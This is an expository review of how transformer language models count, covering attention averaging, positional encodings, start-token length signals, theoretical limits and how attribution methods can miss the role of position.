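# Positional features in transformer counting and the limits of attribution methods

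## Counting tasks, positional information and attribution methods

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current large language models, and counting is one of the simplest tasks researchers use to study how they work. In a typical test, the user gives the model a list that repeats the word "apple" ten times, asks how many times "apple" appears, and requests only a number. The model could reach the correct answer, 10, in two different ways. It could register each "apple" and build up something like a tally, or it could work from where the list begins and ends, because the number of apples in this list is also the number of words.

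Replacing one apple with a banana makes the count differ from the length, since the list still has ten words but only nine apples. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave both lists to five small open models. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B got the plain list right. With a banana near the middle, the 3B model still answered 10, which is consistent with reading off the length of the list but doesn't prove it. The 7B model answered 8, which is neither the length nor the count. The 3B model answered 0 when every word was "banana", so it was not ignoring the words entirely.

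When a transformer counts, does it use the tokens' identities or their positions? If it uses their positions, would the standard tools for explaining a prediction show this? The most familiar of these tools is a heatmap that colours each word by how much it contributed to the answer. On the apple list, a heatmap could well colour the ten apples whether the model used identity or position, and a reader would naturally conclude that the model had counted apples.

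Even the strongest models struggle to count the items in long lists. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, had 205 models count identical items in lists of increasing length, and recorded the length up to which each model usually gave the exact number. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Across release years, the median rose only 1.6-fold, while context windows (the amount of text a model accepts at once) grew about 80-fold. Reasoning at length before answering didn't help overall, with a median change of zero across 77 models that allow reasoning to be turned on or off.

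### Inside a transformer

A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The residual stream at each token position starts as this embedding, and every layer adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

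Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the original transformer from layers that contain an attention step and a feed-forward step. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Stacked into matrices, they give

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

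where $d_k$ is the length of a key. For a single token at position $i$, the head scores each token $j$ by $s_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$. The softmax turns the scores into weights $a_{ij}=e^{s_{ij}}/\sum_l e^{s_{il}}$, and the head outputs $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$. The weights always add up to 1. So a head returns a weighted average of the values and never their sum, which is awkward for counting: ten identical vectors have the same average as twenty, and attention therefore needs some further signal of length before it can tell the two lists apart.

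The feed-forward step (also called the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) acts on each position separately, with the same weights everywhere:

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\,xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2.$$

The MLP layer can convert what attention has already fetched into another form, for instance a fraction into a whole number, but it cannot fetch anything from another token.

Language models that generate text from left to right also apply a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues implement it by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so that their weights are zero. Many models also place a fixed beginning-of-sequence token in front of every input. In all five models that Venkatesh tested, this token received more attention than any other at every layer. It is a convenient reference point because it occurs exactly once and always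 in the same place, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over $i$ tokens gives it a weight of $1/i$.

### Positional encodings

Apart from the mask, nothing described so far depends on word order. A score $q_i\cdot k_j$ is the same whether the two tokens are neighbours or a thousand tokens apart. Designers therefore usually add a positional encoding, a signal that lets the model tell positions apart. The common schemes add this signal at different points in the model, which matters for the explanation methods discussed later.

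Learned encodings are the most direct. The designer reserves one trainable vector $p_i$ for each position up to a maximum length $L$ and adds it to the token's embedding $e_i$ at the input:

$$x_i=e_i+p_i,\qquad 1\le i\le L.$$

GPT-3 works this way. The obvious drawback is that no vector exists for position $L+1$.

Sinusoidal encodings also add a vector at the input, but a fixed formula supplies it. With $d$ the width of the embedding and $t$ numbering pairs of coordinates,

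$$p_{i,2t}=\sin\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2t/d}}\right),\qquad p_{i,2t+1}=\cos\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2t/d}}\right).$$

Each pair behaves like a clock hand. The fastest completes a turn about every six tokens, and the slowest takes close to 63,000. Vaswani and colleagues picked this formula because the encoding at position $i+k$ is a linear function of the encoding at $i$, which they thought would make relative positions easy to learn. They also thought it might work on texts longer than those in training, but it mostly didn't. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, trained a sinusoidal model on 512 tokens and found that its predictions improved for about 20 tokens past that length and got worse after about 50.

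Rotary encoding, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced, leaves the embeddings alone and rotates the queries and keys instead. It splits each query or key into pairs of coordinates and turns pair $t$ of the token at position $m$ by the angle $m\theta_t$, with $\theta_t=10000^{-2(t-1)/d}$. Writing $R_m$ for all these rotations together, and $W_q$ and $W_k$ for the matrices that produce queries and keys,

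$$q_m^\top k_n=(R_mW_qx_m)^\top(R_nW_kx_n)=x_m^\top W_q^\top R_{n-m}W_kx_n.$$

The score depends on the two positions only through their difference, $n-m$. In a pair of dimensions with $\theta_t=1$, the vectors for tokens at positions 7 and 5 rotate by 7 and 5 radians, and the score depends on the 2-radian difference, which is the same for positions 107 and 105. The pairs rotate at different speeds, so some distinguish nearby positions while others distinguish only distant ones. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) plots this variation dimension by dimension. Rotary encoding is now the usual choice, and the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families all use it.

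Press and colleagues proposed something simpler still, a linear distance bias known as ALiBi. It subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}-m_h\,(i-j),\qquad j\le i.$$

Each head has its own constant slope $m_h$. In a model with eight heads, the slopes are $\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\dots,\tfrac1{256}$. For a token ten places back, the head with the largest slope divides the unnormalised weight by about 150, and the head with the smallest slope reduces it by about 4%.

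Finally, a designer can supply no positional encoding and leave the score as plain $q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues found such models competitive with standard ones and could read absolute position from their internal activity. They conjecture that this information comes from the causal mask, which lets the model estimate how many tokens precede each one. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) included this option among five schemes they compared on inputs longer than those used in training.

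Learned and sinusoidal position vectors are added to the residual stream. Rotary encoding and ALiBi change only the attention scores and, as Press and colleagues point out, put no positional information into the values. Llama models use rotary encoding, so if their residual stream carries a token's position, the model has computed it. It therefore helps to distinguish the positional encoding, which the designer supplies, from a positional representation, which is any internal activity that carries a token's position, whatever its origin. Both differ from a count representation, which carries how many items of some kind have occurred. Researchers also use the term "positional features" for single directions or units that respond more to a token's position than to its identity.

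Position can considerably affect a head's behaviour even in ordinary text. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) studied the first layer of GPT-2 Small, which uses learned positional encodings, and approximated each attention weight as a positional factor times a content factor, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. The positional factor is the pattern a head would show if all tokens were identical. Some heads concentrated on nearby tokens, some faded slowly with distance, and some spread almost evenly. For the six heads Gibson examined most closely, the approximation typically misplaced only about 5% of the attention. A list of identical apples is close to the case the positional factor describes, because its items differ only in position.

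### The tasks

Several tasks go under the name of counting, and they make different demands.

| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | How many tokens are in: a b b a c | 5 |
| Count of one item | How many a's are in: a a b b a c c d a | 4 |
| Count modulo *k* | Length of a a a a a a a, modulo 3 | 1 |
| Count inside a marked region | How many 1s are between the brackets in: 1 0 [ 1 1 0 ] 1 | 2 |
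| Characters since the last line break | A new line so far reads: the quick brown | 15 |

The last token's index alone gives the total length, whatever the tokens are. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), the source of the table's example of counting one item, defines the target as the number of positions $i$ at which the token $x_i$ equals the final token $x_n$. A model has to compare tokens to compute this count correctly, unless the data happen to make position a good substitute.

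Modular counting requires only the remainder when the count is divided by $k$, so a signal that repeats every $k$ tokens would be enough. The choice of positional encoding affects which counting tasks a small model can learn. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024), models with sinusoidal or learned encodings generalised on both modular counting and selective counting, where only some items qualify. Models without an encoding were competitive only on selective counting.

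Marked regions add a boundary that the model must find first. The line-break task adds unequal steps because tokens differ in length. For example, "the" adds three characters to the total, "quick" adds five, and spaces also count. It is also the only task here that language models learn from ordinary text. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied it in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has to anticipate where lines end in fixed-width text.

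### Index, distance, place and count

Take the short string "List: apple, apple, banana, apple", with a beginning-of-sequence token in front. Suppose that each word and each punctuation mark is one token, and number the beginning-of-sequence token 0. At the four fruit words, four quantities that one might loosely call "position" or "count" have these values:

| | apple | apple | banana | apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
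| Absolute token index | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Distance from the colon | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Place in the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Apples so far | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Without the commas, the items' distances from the colon are 1, 2, 3, 4, the same as their places in the list. If the banana is also replaced with an apple, the running count of apples matches these numbers too, and the absolute index is always exactly 2 larger. The same is true of the ten-apple prompt, so a correct answer there is almost no evidence of which quantity the model used.

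Even with the commas kept, the index in the table is always twice the place plus one, so any linear readout that fits one will fit the other equally well. To separate the quantities, an experimenter has to break this regularity. A longer introduction before the list shifts the absolute index and leaves the other three rows unchanged. A fruit whose name takes three tokens increases the index and distance of every later item but not its place. At an item that isn't an apple, such as the banana, the count of apples stays the same while the other quantities increase.

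Dai and Fan put a separator between items, so their sequences had roughly twice as many tokens as items. They also found that the choice of symbols matters. One leading model counted the letter "a" up to 89 with commas between the letters, but only up to 19 with section signs (§). If each symbol is one token, neither a pure tally of items nor a pure reading of token positions should produce this difference, so real models probably do something messier than either.

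### Attribution, probes and patching

Attribution methods divide the credit for a prediction among a model's inputs or internal parts. A token's share is called its relevance, and a heatmap plots relevance over the text. One simple method multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to that input, which measures roughly how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what changes the output. Researchers often test this by deleting the tokens with the highest relevance and checking whether the prediction changes sharply.

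Probes instead test whether a quantity is present inside the network. A researcher records the model's internal activity on many inputs and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to predict the quantity. Venkatesh did this with lists of 3 to 15 repeated words, and the probe explained over 99% of the variation in the count from the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B onward. But because the lists contained only the repeated word, the count equaled the length of the list and differed from the length of the whole prompt by a constant, so the probe may have relied on position.

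A probe can also find information that the model never uses. In six open models, Dai and Fan could read the running count from a direction in the final token's activations, but changing the activations along that direction almost never changed the answer.

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses particular internal states to produce its answer. The researcher runs the model on one input, replaces some of its internal states with those saved from another input, and checks whether the answer changes. Dai and Fan replaced the internal states of the last few items in a list with those from a list of a different length, and the other list's count carried forward. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies patching to letter counting in the Llama and Gemma families, replacing the residual stream, attention heads and feed-forward layers in turn. Patching also shows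 at which layer a model stops relying on part of its input, because replacing the states for that part no longer affects the answer. *Getting to the Point* (2026) uses it this way on a model that counts objects in pictures, swapping in the internal states of another image at successive layers.

### How position drops out of an explanation

An explanation method can miss the role of position because it gives positional encodings no credit, merges scores across positions, or treats attention patterns as fixed.

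Missing credit is easiest to see with learned encodings. The network's input at each position is the sum $e_i+p_i$, so a heatmap built from the embeddings alone omits the relevance that belongs to $p_i$. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, found this gap throughout earlier work on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that passes the output score backward through the layers by fixed sharing rules. Relevance in LRP is supposed to add up to the same total at every layer, a property called conservation, and they prove that ignoring the share of encodings added at the input violates it. The omission could be serious on the apple list, because all ten apples have the same embedding and whatever distinguishes the tenth from the fifth has to come from the encoding or the mask.

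Merging scores across positions happens mostly in the search for circuits, the small subsets of a model's components and connections that are enough to perform a task. Automatic methods usually give each connection one score for the whole text. If a connection's effect on the right answer is +3 at one token and −3 at another, its total is zero and the search may discard it. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes this cancellation and an opposite error, in which a connection that matters greatly at one position ranks below others that matter a little everywhere.

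How much of the score cancels depends on the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recomputed the scores position by position in five models and found that 7–13% of the total cancelled. That is a modest share, but 64–74% of the total was at the one position where the model makes its prediction, which leaves less room for cancellation. More could well cancel in a counting task where every list item contributes.

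An attribution graph maps, for one prompt, which learned features influenced which others and the output. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* builds these graphs by replacing the feed-forward layers with a more interpretable substitute and tracing effects from feature to feature, while holding the attention weights at their values from the original run. Such a graph can show what an attention head carried from the fifth apple to the answer, but not why the head attended to the fifth apple. This is a large limitation for models with rotary encoding or ALiBi, because these encodings act only on the attention scores.

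To address this limitation, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and adds the result to attribution graphs. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also traces what causes each head to attend where it does and includes the rotary rotation in the attention score, but it tests the method on a task about identifying people in a sentence, not on counting.

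## Why attention needs a length signal to count

Attention averages over tokens, so it preserves their proportions but not their totals. Yehudai and colleagues show this with a duplication argument. A transformer with neither a positional encoding nor a causal mask gives the same output for "a b a" as for that string written twice, "a b a a b a", even though the number of a's goes from 2 to 4.

Grouping identical tokens shows why. If token $u$ occurs $c_u$ times, a head with query $q$ returns

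$$\frac{\sum_u c_u\,e^{q\cdot k_u/\sqrt{d_k}}\,v_u}{\sum_u c_u\,e^{q\cdot k_u/\sqrt{d_k}}}.$$

Writing the string twice doubles every $c_u$, and the factor of 2 cancels. A head that weights all tokens equally gives the a's 2/3 of its attention in the short string and 4/6 in the long one. The feed-forward step can't restore the difference, because it acts on each position separately. So the long string still enters the second layer as an exact double of the short one, and the same argument applies there and at every later layer. Such a network could tell whether a's outnumber b's, but not how many a's there are.

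Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, prove the same result with the strings "10" and "1100". Their proof assumes a transformer with neither positional encodings nor a causal mask, and it doesn't carry over to a model that has either. Their wording, "without positional encodings and a causal attention mechanism", is easy to misread as saying that a causal model without encodings cannot count.

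The mask starts to make a difference at the second layer. The last token attends to the whole string, so one layer gives it the same output for both strings, but each earlier token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. With equal weights, the shares of a's at the three positions of "a b a" are 1, 1/2, 2/3. In the doubled string, the next three shares are 3/4, 3/5, 2/3 instead of a repeat of the first three. A second layer that averages these shares outputs about 0.72 for the short string and 0.70 for the long one.

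The mask doesn't help, however, if every token in the input is identical, as in "apple apple apple". In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025), Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues prove that a model without positional encodings then gives the same output at every position, because any average of identical vectors is that same vector.

### A token that occurs exactly once

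A beginning-of-sequence token solves this problem because it appears only once, however often the text after it repeats. If attention is spread equally over this token and the $n$ tokens after it, its share is $1/(n+1)$.

| String after the start token | Share of the a's | Share of the start token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b a | 2/4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| a b a a b a | 4/7 | 1/7 | 4 |

The ratio of the two shares equals the count because the unknown length $n+1$ appears in both and cancels. The head still only averages, but the share $1/(n+1)$ now provides a reference for a count of one.

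This works without a mask, and the special token can be at either end of the string. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) uses an end marker in a model with neither a mask nor a positional encoding. Its result is compatible with the proofs above, which concern strings where every token is duplicated.

The mask adds information about each token's position. Without it, every token receives the same $1/(n+1)$, which gives the length of the text but not where any token stands. With a mask and a start token, the token $t$ places after the start receives $1/(t+1)$, which depends on its own position. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad et al., 2023) uses this to prove that the first layer of a model without positional encodings can recover absolute positions. Later layers can then compute distances. For example,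 if the query at position $i$ contains the coordinates $(i,1)$ and the key at position $j$ contains $(1,-j)$, their dot product includes $i-j$.

A head can also be selective, for example by attending equally to the a's and the start token and ignoring everything else. The start token's share is then $1/(c+1)$, where $c$ is the number of a's: 1/3 for "a b a" and 1/5 for the doubled string. Adding b's doesn't change this share, so it is a count representation, whereas $1/(t+1)$ is a positional representation. *Contextual Counting* (Golkar, Pettee et al., 2024) reports a selective head of this kind in a small trained model. Both mechanisms use the start token, so seeing a head attend to it doesn't by itself show which quantity the head computes.

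Comparing a count with a fixed number is easier than reporting it. To check whether there are more than three a's, a network only needs the sign of

$$\frac{c}{n+1}-3\cdot\frac{1}{n+1},$$

and it never has to divide. Sälzer and colleagues extend this to products of counts. Suppose every position already holds the share of a's, which is 2/4 for "a b a" with its marker. A feed-forward layer keeps this value where the token is b and sets it to zero elsewhere. Averaging again gives $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac24=\tfrac{2}{16}$, which is the number of a's times the number of b's, divided by $(n+1)^2$. Repeating the step gives higher powers. Multiplying by the marker's share brings all terms to the same denominator, and the network can then test any polynomial inequality between counts, such as whether the square of the number of a's exceeds the number of b's.

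Polynomial inequalities can't express parity, which is whether the number of a's is even, because the answer flips with each additional a and a nonzero polynomial changes sign only finitely many times. Sälzer and colleagues prove that transformers can't compute parity if they have no positional encoding and no mask, and their heads split attention equally among the top-scoring tokens. They also cite earlier work that built a softmax transformer for parity using a positional encoding, so this limit doesn't apply to transformers in general.

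### The cost of an exact count

To count exactly, a model needs a length signal, and it must also distinguish different tokens and turn a fraction into a whole number. Yehudai and colleagues examine what this takes when the model must report how often the last token has occurred. Let $d$ be the embedding dimension, $m$ the vocabulary size and $n$ the length of the text.

If $d\ge m$, each token can have its own coordinate, and a head with equal weights produces a histogram. For "a a b b a c c d a" this is $(4/9,\,2/9,\,2/9,\,1/9)$. The residual stream adds the vector of the last token, $(1,0,0,0)$. A feed-forward layer with $d$ hidden units can then subtract 1 from every coordinate and set negative results to zero, which leaves 4/9, the share of a's. Because a softmax head averages, this construction by Yehudai and colleagues also needs the length, from an encoding or a start token, to turn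 4/9 into 4. They write the histogram as a sum, which gives 4 directly, and conclude that one layer with one head solves the task perfectly.

Language models typically have many more tokens ($m$) than embedding dimensions ($d$), so some embeddings have to overlap. If $m\ge 2d$ and all embeddings have length 1, at least one pair has a dot product of magnitude $1/\sqrt{2d-1}$ or more, which is about 0.09 for $d=64$. In a text with 32 copies of each token in that pair, the histogram's answer is wrong by at least 2.8. Yehudai and colleagues prove that this method's worst error grows at least as fast as $\sqrt n$ when the text length $n$ equals the dimension.

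Their alternative, CountAttend, needs only $d>\log m$. The last token attends strongly to copies of itself and weakly to everything else. Give each match a score of 5 and each other token a score of 0. In the nine-token example, each of the four a's then gets a weight of

$$\frac{e^5}{4e^5+5}\approx 0.248,$$

close to 1/4. A positional vector marks the last token, so the network can read the weight on that one copy, which is approximately $1/c$. The marked token has the same role here as the start token did above: it occurs once, and its share shrinks as the count grows. The scores must increase with $\log n$ to keep the non-matching tokens from drowning out the signal.

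The feed-forward layer still has to convert $1/c$ into $c$. A layer with one set of hidden ReLU units computes a function made of straight pieces, and each unit adds at most one bend. Yehudai and colleagues give a construction with a number of units proportional to $n$, and state as a lemma that no narrower layer will work. Their proof is wrong to require a bend at least once in every three counts. For example, the straight line that joins the points for 97 and 100 stays within about 0.02 of the correct value, and the tolerance is half a count. In general, a straight piece between counts $p$ and $q$ is off by at most $(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2$, so roughly $2\sqrt n$ pieces keep the error within a quarter of a count. For a text of 10,000 tokens, about 200 hidden units are enough.

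Precision is probably the more serious problem. Since $1/100$ and $1/101$ differ by only 0.0001, small errors in the attention weights change the answer. At a count of 10,000 the difference is about $10^{-8}$.

Yehudai and colleagues also bound the error for transformers of any depth. They consider $N$ copies of one token followed by one more token. If the extra token matches the others, the count is $N+1$, and if it doesn't, the count is 1. When $m$ is large and $d$ is fixed, some two tokens must have nearly the same embedding, and a network that responds only gradually to its input will give both texts similar answers. With $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer, embeddings of length at most $R$, value matrices of norm at most $K_1$ and feed-forward layers that amplify differences at most $K_2$-fold, the error on some text is at least

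$$\frac N2-\frac{(HK_1K_2)^L R}{m^{1/d}-1}.$$

For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a dimension of 4,096, the factor $1/(m^{1/d}-1)$ is about 355. The bound is therefore uninformative for lists shorter than about 710 tokens even if the product $(HK_1K_2)^LR$ is only 1, and this product is likely to be enormous in a model with dozens of heads and layers. The proof also assumes that averaging over a run of identical tokens returns the token's own value vector. This isn't true when the input includes position vectors, so the bound is best read as a result about models without them.

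A stronger result holds for a harder task, reporting the count of the most frequent token. For a single layer with $h$ heads and $p$ bits of precision, the product $dhp$ must grow at least in proportion to the smaller of $m$ and $n$, however large the feed-forward layer is. The proof considers two people who each hold half of the text, with no token repeated within either half. The top count is 2 if the halves share a token and 1 if they don't. The two people can run the attention layer together by exchanging only partial sums, about $dhp$ bits in all. By a classic theorem, deciding whether two such sets overlap takes a number of bits proportional to their size, so $dhp$ must grow at least that fast. This argument doesn't extend to deeper models, which can pass information between positions through all $n$ token vectors.

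### When long texts become indistinguishable

A model with a length signal must still store it at finite precision. The bfloat16 format, common in language models, keeps about eight significant binary digits. By $n=200$, it rounds some neighbouring values of $1/n$ to the same number. A network could postpone this problem by spreading the signal over several coordinates.

Barbero and colleagues prove a more general result, which they call representational collapse. They compare a text with the same text plus one more copy of its last token. As the text gets longer, the extra copy changes each average less, and the two final representations at the last position become arbitrarily close. Past some length, a model with finite precision must give both texts the same count, so at least one count is wrong. The two texts have to end in the same token because the residual stream carries the last token's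 embedding forward directly, and different embeddings would keep the representations apart.

The theorem also assumes that the positional encoding's effect fades to zero with distance. The extra copy pushes all earlier tokens one place further from the end, and the averages converge only if the effect of this shift vanishes. Standard rotary encoding doesn't satisfy the assumption, because its rotations continue at the same speed however far apart two tokens are. Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) prove in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that in long contexts rotary attention is no more likely to favour nearer positions than much more distant ones. Barbero and colleagues themselves give an example of two alternating score patterns whose attention weights never converge, and note that some choices of encoding might avoid the collapse.

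So the theorem does not cover the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but Barbero and colleagues tested Gemma 7B directly. They asked it to count the ones in a sequence of ones, with and without an extra one at the end. At around 50 tokens, the difference between the last-layer representations was already close to the limit of machine precision. The difference shrank more slowly when they used random digits instead of ones. On a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the representations well apart. They also found that Gemini 1.5 answered 100 far more often than any other number on counting tasks. We would expect this if the model could no longer distinguish nearby lengths, but a tendency to give round numbers would produce the same result.

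### What rotary encodings can express

Rotary encoding uses rotations, which suggests that it could compute remainders. If one pair of coordinates turns by 120° per token and the start token's angle stays fixed, the cosine of the angle between a token and the start token is 1 when the token's position is a multiple of 3 and −1/2 otherwise. At position 7, the total rotation is 840°, or two full turns plus 120°, so a head tuned to an angle of 120° detects a remainder of 1.

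*Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) formalises this idea for transformers with fixed precision, a single set of weights for texts of every length, and rotations that all repeat after a whole number of tokens. It proves that these models recognise exactly the patterns that can be defined by combining two kinds of test with "and", "or" and "not". One test is whether some earlier token met a condition, and the other is what remainder a position leaves when divided by a fixed number. Sinusoidal encodings with whole-number periods are equally powerful.

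The remainders are of positions, so they match the remainders of a count only when every item is the same. Jerad and colleagues prove that their periodic models cannot compute parity, the simplest modular count of a symbol, once other items can appear anywhere.

Standard rotary encoding is not periodic in this sense. Its fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token, and since a full turn is $2\pi$ radians, no whole number of tokens ever brings it back to exactly the same angle. Jerad and colleagues show that such rotations can instead let a head look back a fixed number of tokens, up to a length that depends on numerical precision. A head that uses only the fastest pair to look back $k$ tokens can score position $j$ from position $i$ by

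$$C\cos(i-k-j),$$

which is largest at $j=i-k$. But 44 radians is very nearly seven full turns, so a token 44 places before the target scores within 0.02% of the target itself. A larger $C$ widens the gap, but longer texts bring closer coincidences: 710 radians differs from 113 full turns by only about 0.00006 radians.

In these proofs, how much a model can count depends heavily on where it rounds. Jerad and colleagues round every number, including the attention weights, so a share like $1/(n+1)$ becomes zero when $n$ is large enough. Without an encoding, such a model can check whether a text has at least three a's, but it can't check whether there are more a's than b's in texts of every length. *Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) describes masked transformers without encodings in a logic that can count earlier tokens and compare the totals. Sinusoidal encodings add remainders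 of token positions to this logic.

To count selected items, a rotary head must respond to both what a token is and where it is, and these demands conflict as texts get longer. Wu, Du and Peng (2026) analyse this conflict in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*. In a typical setup with a context of 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair of coordinates completes over 5,000 turns and the slowest about a hundredth of one. Without the fast pairs, a head can't distinguish neighbouring positions, but their fluctuations may reverse how it ranks two tokens, so that a head that should score "apple" above "banana" does the opposite at some distances. Under stated conditions, Wu and colleagues derive a context length beyond which a single head comparing two given tokens must fail in at least one of these ways. In experiments by Du and colleagues, adding heads and layers didn't remove the limitations they had proved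 for rotary attention, but Wu and colleagues raised accuracy on some long-context tasks by up to 25 percentage points just by rescaling the fast pairs.

### Possible solutions and learned ones

Most of these proofs show either that suitable weights exist or that none do. A proof that none exist applies to every model that meets its assumptions, however the model is trained, but a proof that they exist doesn't show that training will find them.

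Jerad and colleagues trained small models to recognise strings of even length, using strings of at most 40 tokens, and tested them on lengths up to 500. The best model with periodic rotary encoding was right every time, while periodic sinusoidal encoding, which is just as powerful in theory, never did better than chance. Standard rotary encoding also failed to generalise perfectly at every setting they tried.

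A model without positional encodings can work out positions from the causal mask, but Gelberg and colleagues prove that its attention develops positional preferences slowly at first. Token embeddings start out nearly identical, so the attention is nearly uniform and the gradients that would change it are small. Rotary encoding provides a positional signal from the first step, and in their experiments it gave a lower loss throughout training.

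Theorists trying to predict which solutions training will find often use C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count earlier tokens and compare the counts using linear inequalities. If a C-RASP program can solve a task, a transformer without positional encodings should learn a solution that also works on longer texts. However, *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that this guarantee holds for an idealised learning procedure that sees ever longer inputs, which real training only approximates. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) notes that transformers may fail on longer inputs even for patterns that they can express and have learned at a fixed length.

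C-RASP can also underestimate what transformers can do. Sälzer and colleagues trained models without positional encodings to check whether the number of b's is at most the number of a's raised to a power between 1 and 5. For powers above 1, no C-RASP program can express this condition. The models were still at least 94% accurate on strings up to twice as long as any in training.

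## What small transformers learn when trained to count

Researchers train small transformers from scratch on counting tasks to see which solutions training finds. They control the encoding and every training example, and the networks are small enough to analyze part by part.

### Counting with no positional information

*Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2025) came closest to removing position altogether. Its models read ten tokens from an alphabet of 32 and must output, at each token, how often it occurs in the whole sequence. For the shorter string "A B D D B B", the correct outputs are 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. The models have one layer, one attention head, and no positional encoding or causal mask, so shuffling the input only shuffles the outputs in the same way. Several versions still reached 100% accuracy or came very close.

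A transformer can learn to count from token identity alone, but every sequence here has ten tokens, so a share of 3/10 always means a count of 3 and the model never has to compute the length. If the same model (without a start token) were given a sequence twice in a row, the duplication argument implies that it would output the same counts, although the correct counts would have doubled.

Behrens and colleagues found two strategies, which divide the computation differently between attention and the feed-forward layer. In relation-based counting, attention does most of the computation by comparing each token with all the others. The share of attention that goes to a start token then depends on the number of matches. The feed-forward layer only has to process this one quantity, so a single hidden unit is enough in theory. A trained model with two hidden units was 99.9% accurate.

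This trained model seems to rely on the fixed length in a way that its accuracy doesn't reveal. Its tokens attended less to their own copies than to different tokens. Write $w_=$ for the unnormalised weight on a copy, $w_{\ne}$ for the larger weight on a different token and $w_0$ for the weight on the start token. For a token that occurs $c$ times, the start token's share is then

$$\frac{w_0}{w_0+c\,w_{=}+(10-c)\,w_{\ne}}.$$

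The share rises with $c$ because more copies leave fewer non-matching tokens. The head in effect measures the number of non-matching tokens, which gives the count only because the total is always ten. Adding ten non-matching tokens would lower the share, just as a smaller count does.

Without a start token, the softmax rules out relation-based counting, because the attention weights add up to 1 whatever the count is. When Behrens and colleagues removed the softmax, models with a single hidden unit counted almost perfectly without a start token. With the softmax, models without a start token approached 100% only when they had about 32 embedding dimensions and 32 hidden units, one of each for every symbol in the alphabet. These models had learned inventory-based counting, which is essentially the histogram method from the previous section, with the feed-forward layer extracting the share of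 the symbol being counted. To check this, Behrens and colleagues fed the feed-forward layer artificial mixtures of three symbols. Its output depended mainly on the share of the symbol that the residual stream carried forward, and only weakly on the shares of the other two.

One variant could use position because it replaces attention with a learned 10-by-10 table of mixing weights that depend only on the tokens' positions. In the trained model that Behrens and colleagues inspected, the weights were nearly even, at about 0.16 for a token's own position and 0.09 for each of the others. Token order doesn't affect the answer in this task, and training didn't produce any elaborate use of it.

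### Counting inside a marked region

Token order matters when the model has to find a region before counting in it. In *Contextual Counting*, the input is a string of 512 tokens containing zeros, ones and four pairs of square brackets. The model must count the ones in each bracketed region. Golkar and colleagues used an encoder and a decoder, each with one layer and one attention head. The encoder reads the string, and the decoder takes a region's index and outputs a probability for each possible count.

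The best models with a causal mask were close to 100% accurate, while models with full attention did very poorly. Full attention can't work here without a positional encoding, because the network treats every reordering of the string alike. With ALiBi, a head still can't distinguish earlier tokens from later ones, because the penalty depends only on distance. Golkar and colleagues give this as the reason that neither ALiBi nor rotary encoding helps, but rotary encoding lets a head favour tokens a chosen number of places back, so the rotary failures probably have more to do with training than with what the architecture can express.

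The most accurate model had a causal mask, a start token and no positional encoding. In its encoder, each 1 attends only to the brackets before it. A 1 inside the $k$-th region has $k$ opening brackets and $k-1$ closing brackets before it, so the share of opening brackets is

$$\frac{k}{2k-1},$$

which is 1, 2/3, 3/5 and 4/7 for the four regions. Between regions it is exactly 1/2. The model can therefore recognise the region from a comparison of bracket counts, however many digits lie between the brackets. The decoder contains the selective head mentioned in the previous section, which attends only to the ones in the requested region and to the start token. The predicted distribution peaks at the right number but widens for larger counts, as we would expect from a signal like $1/(c+1)$.

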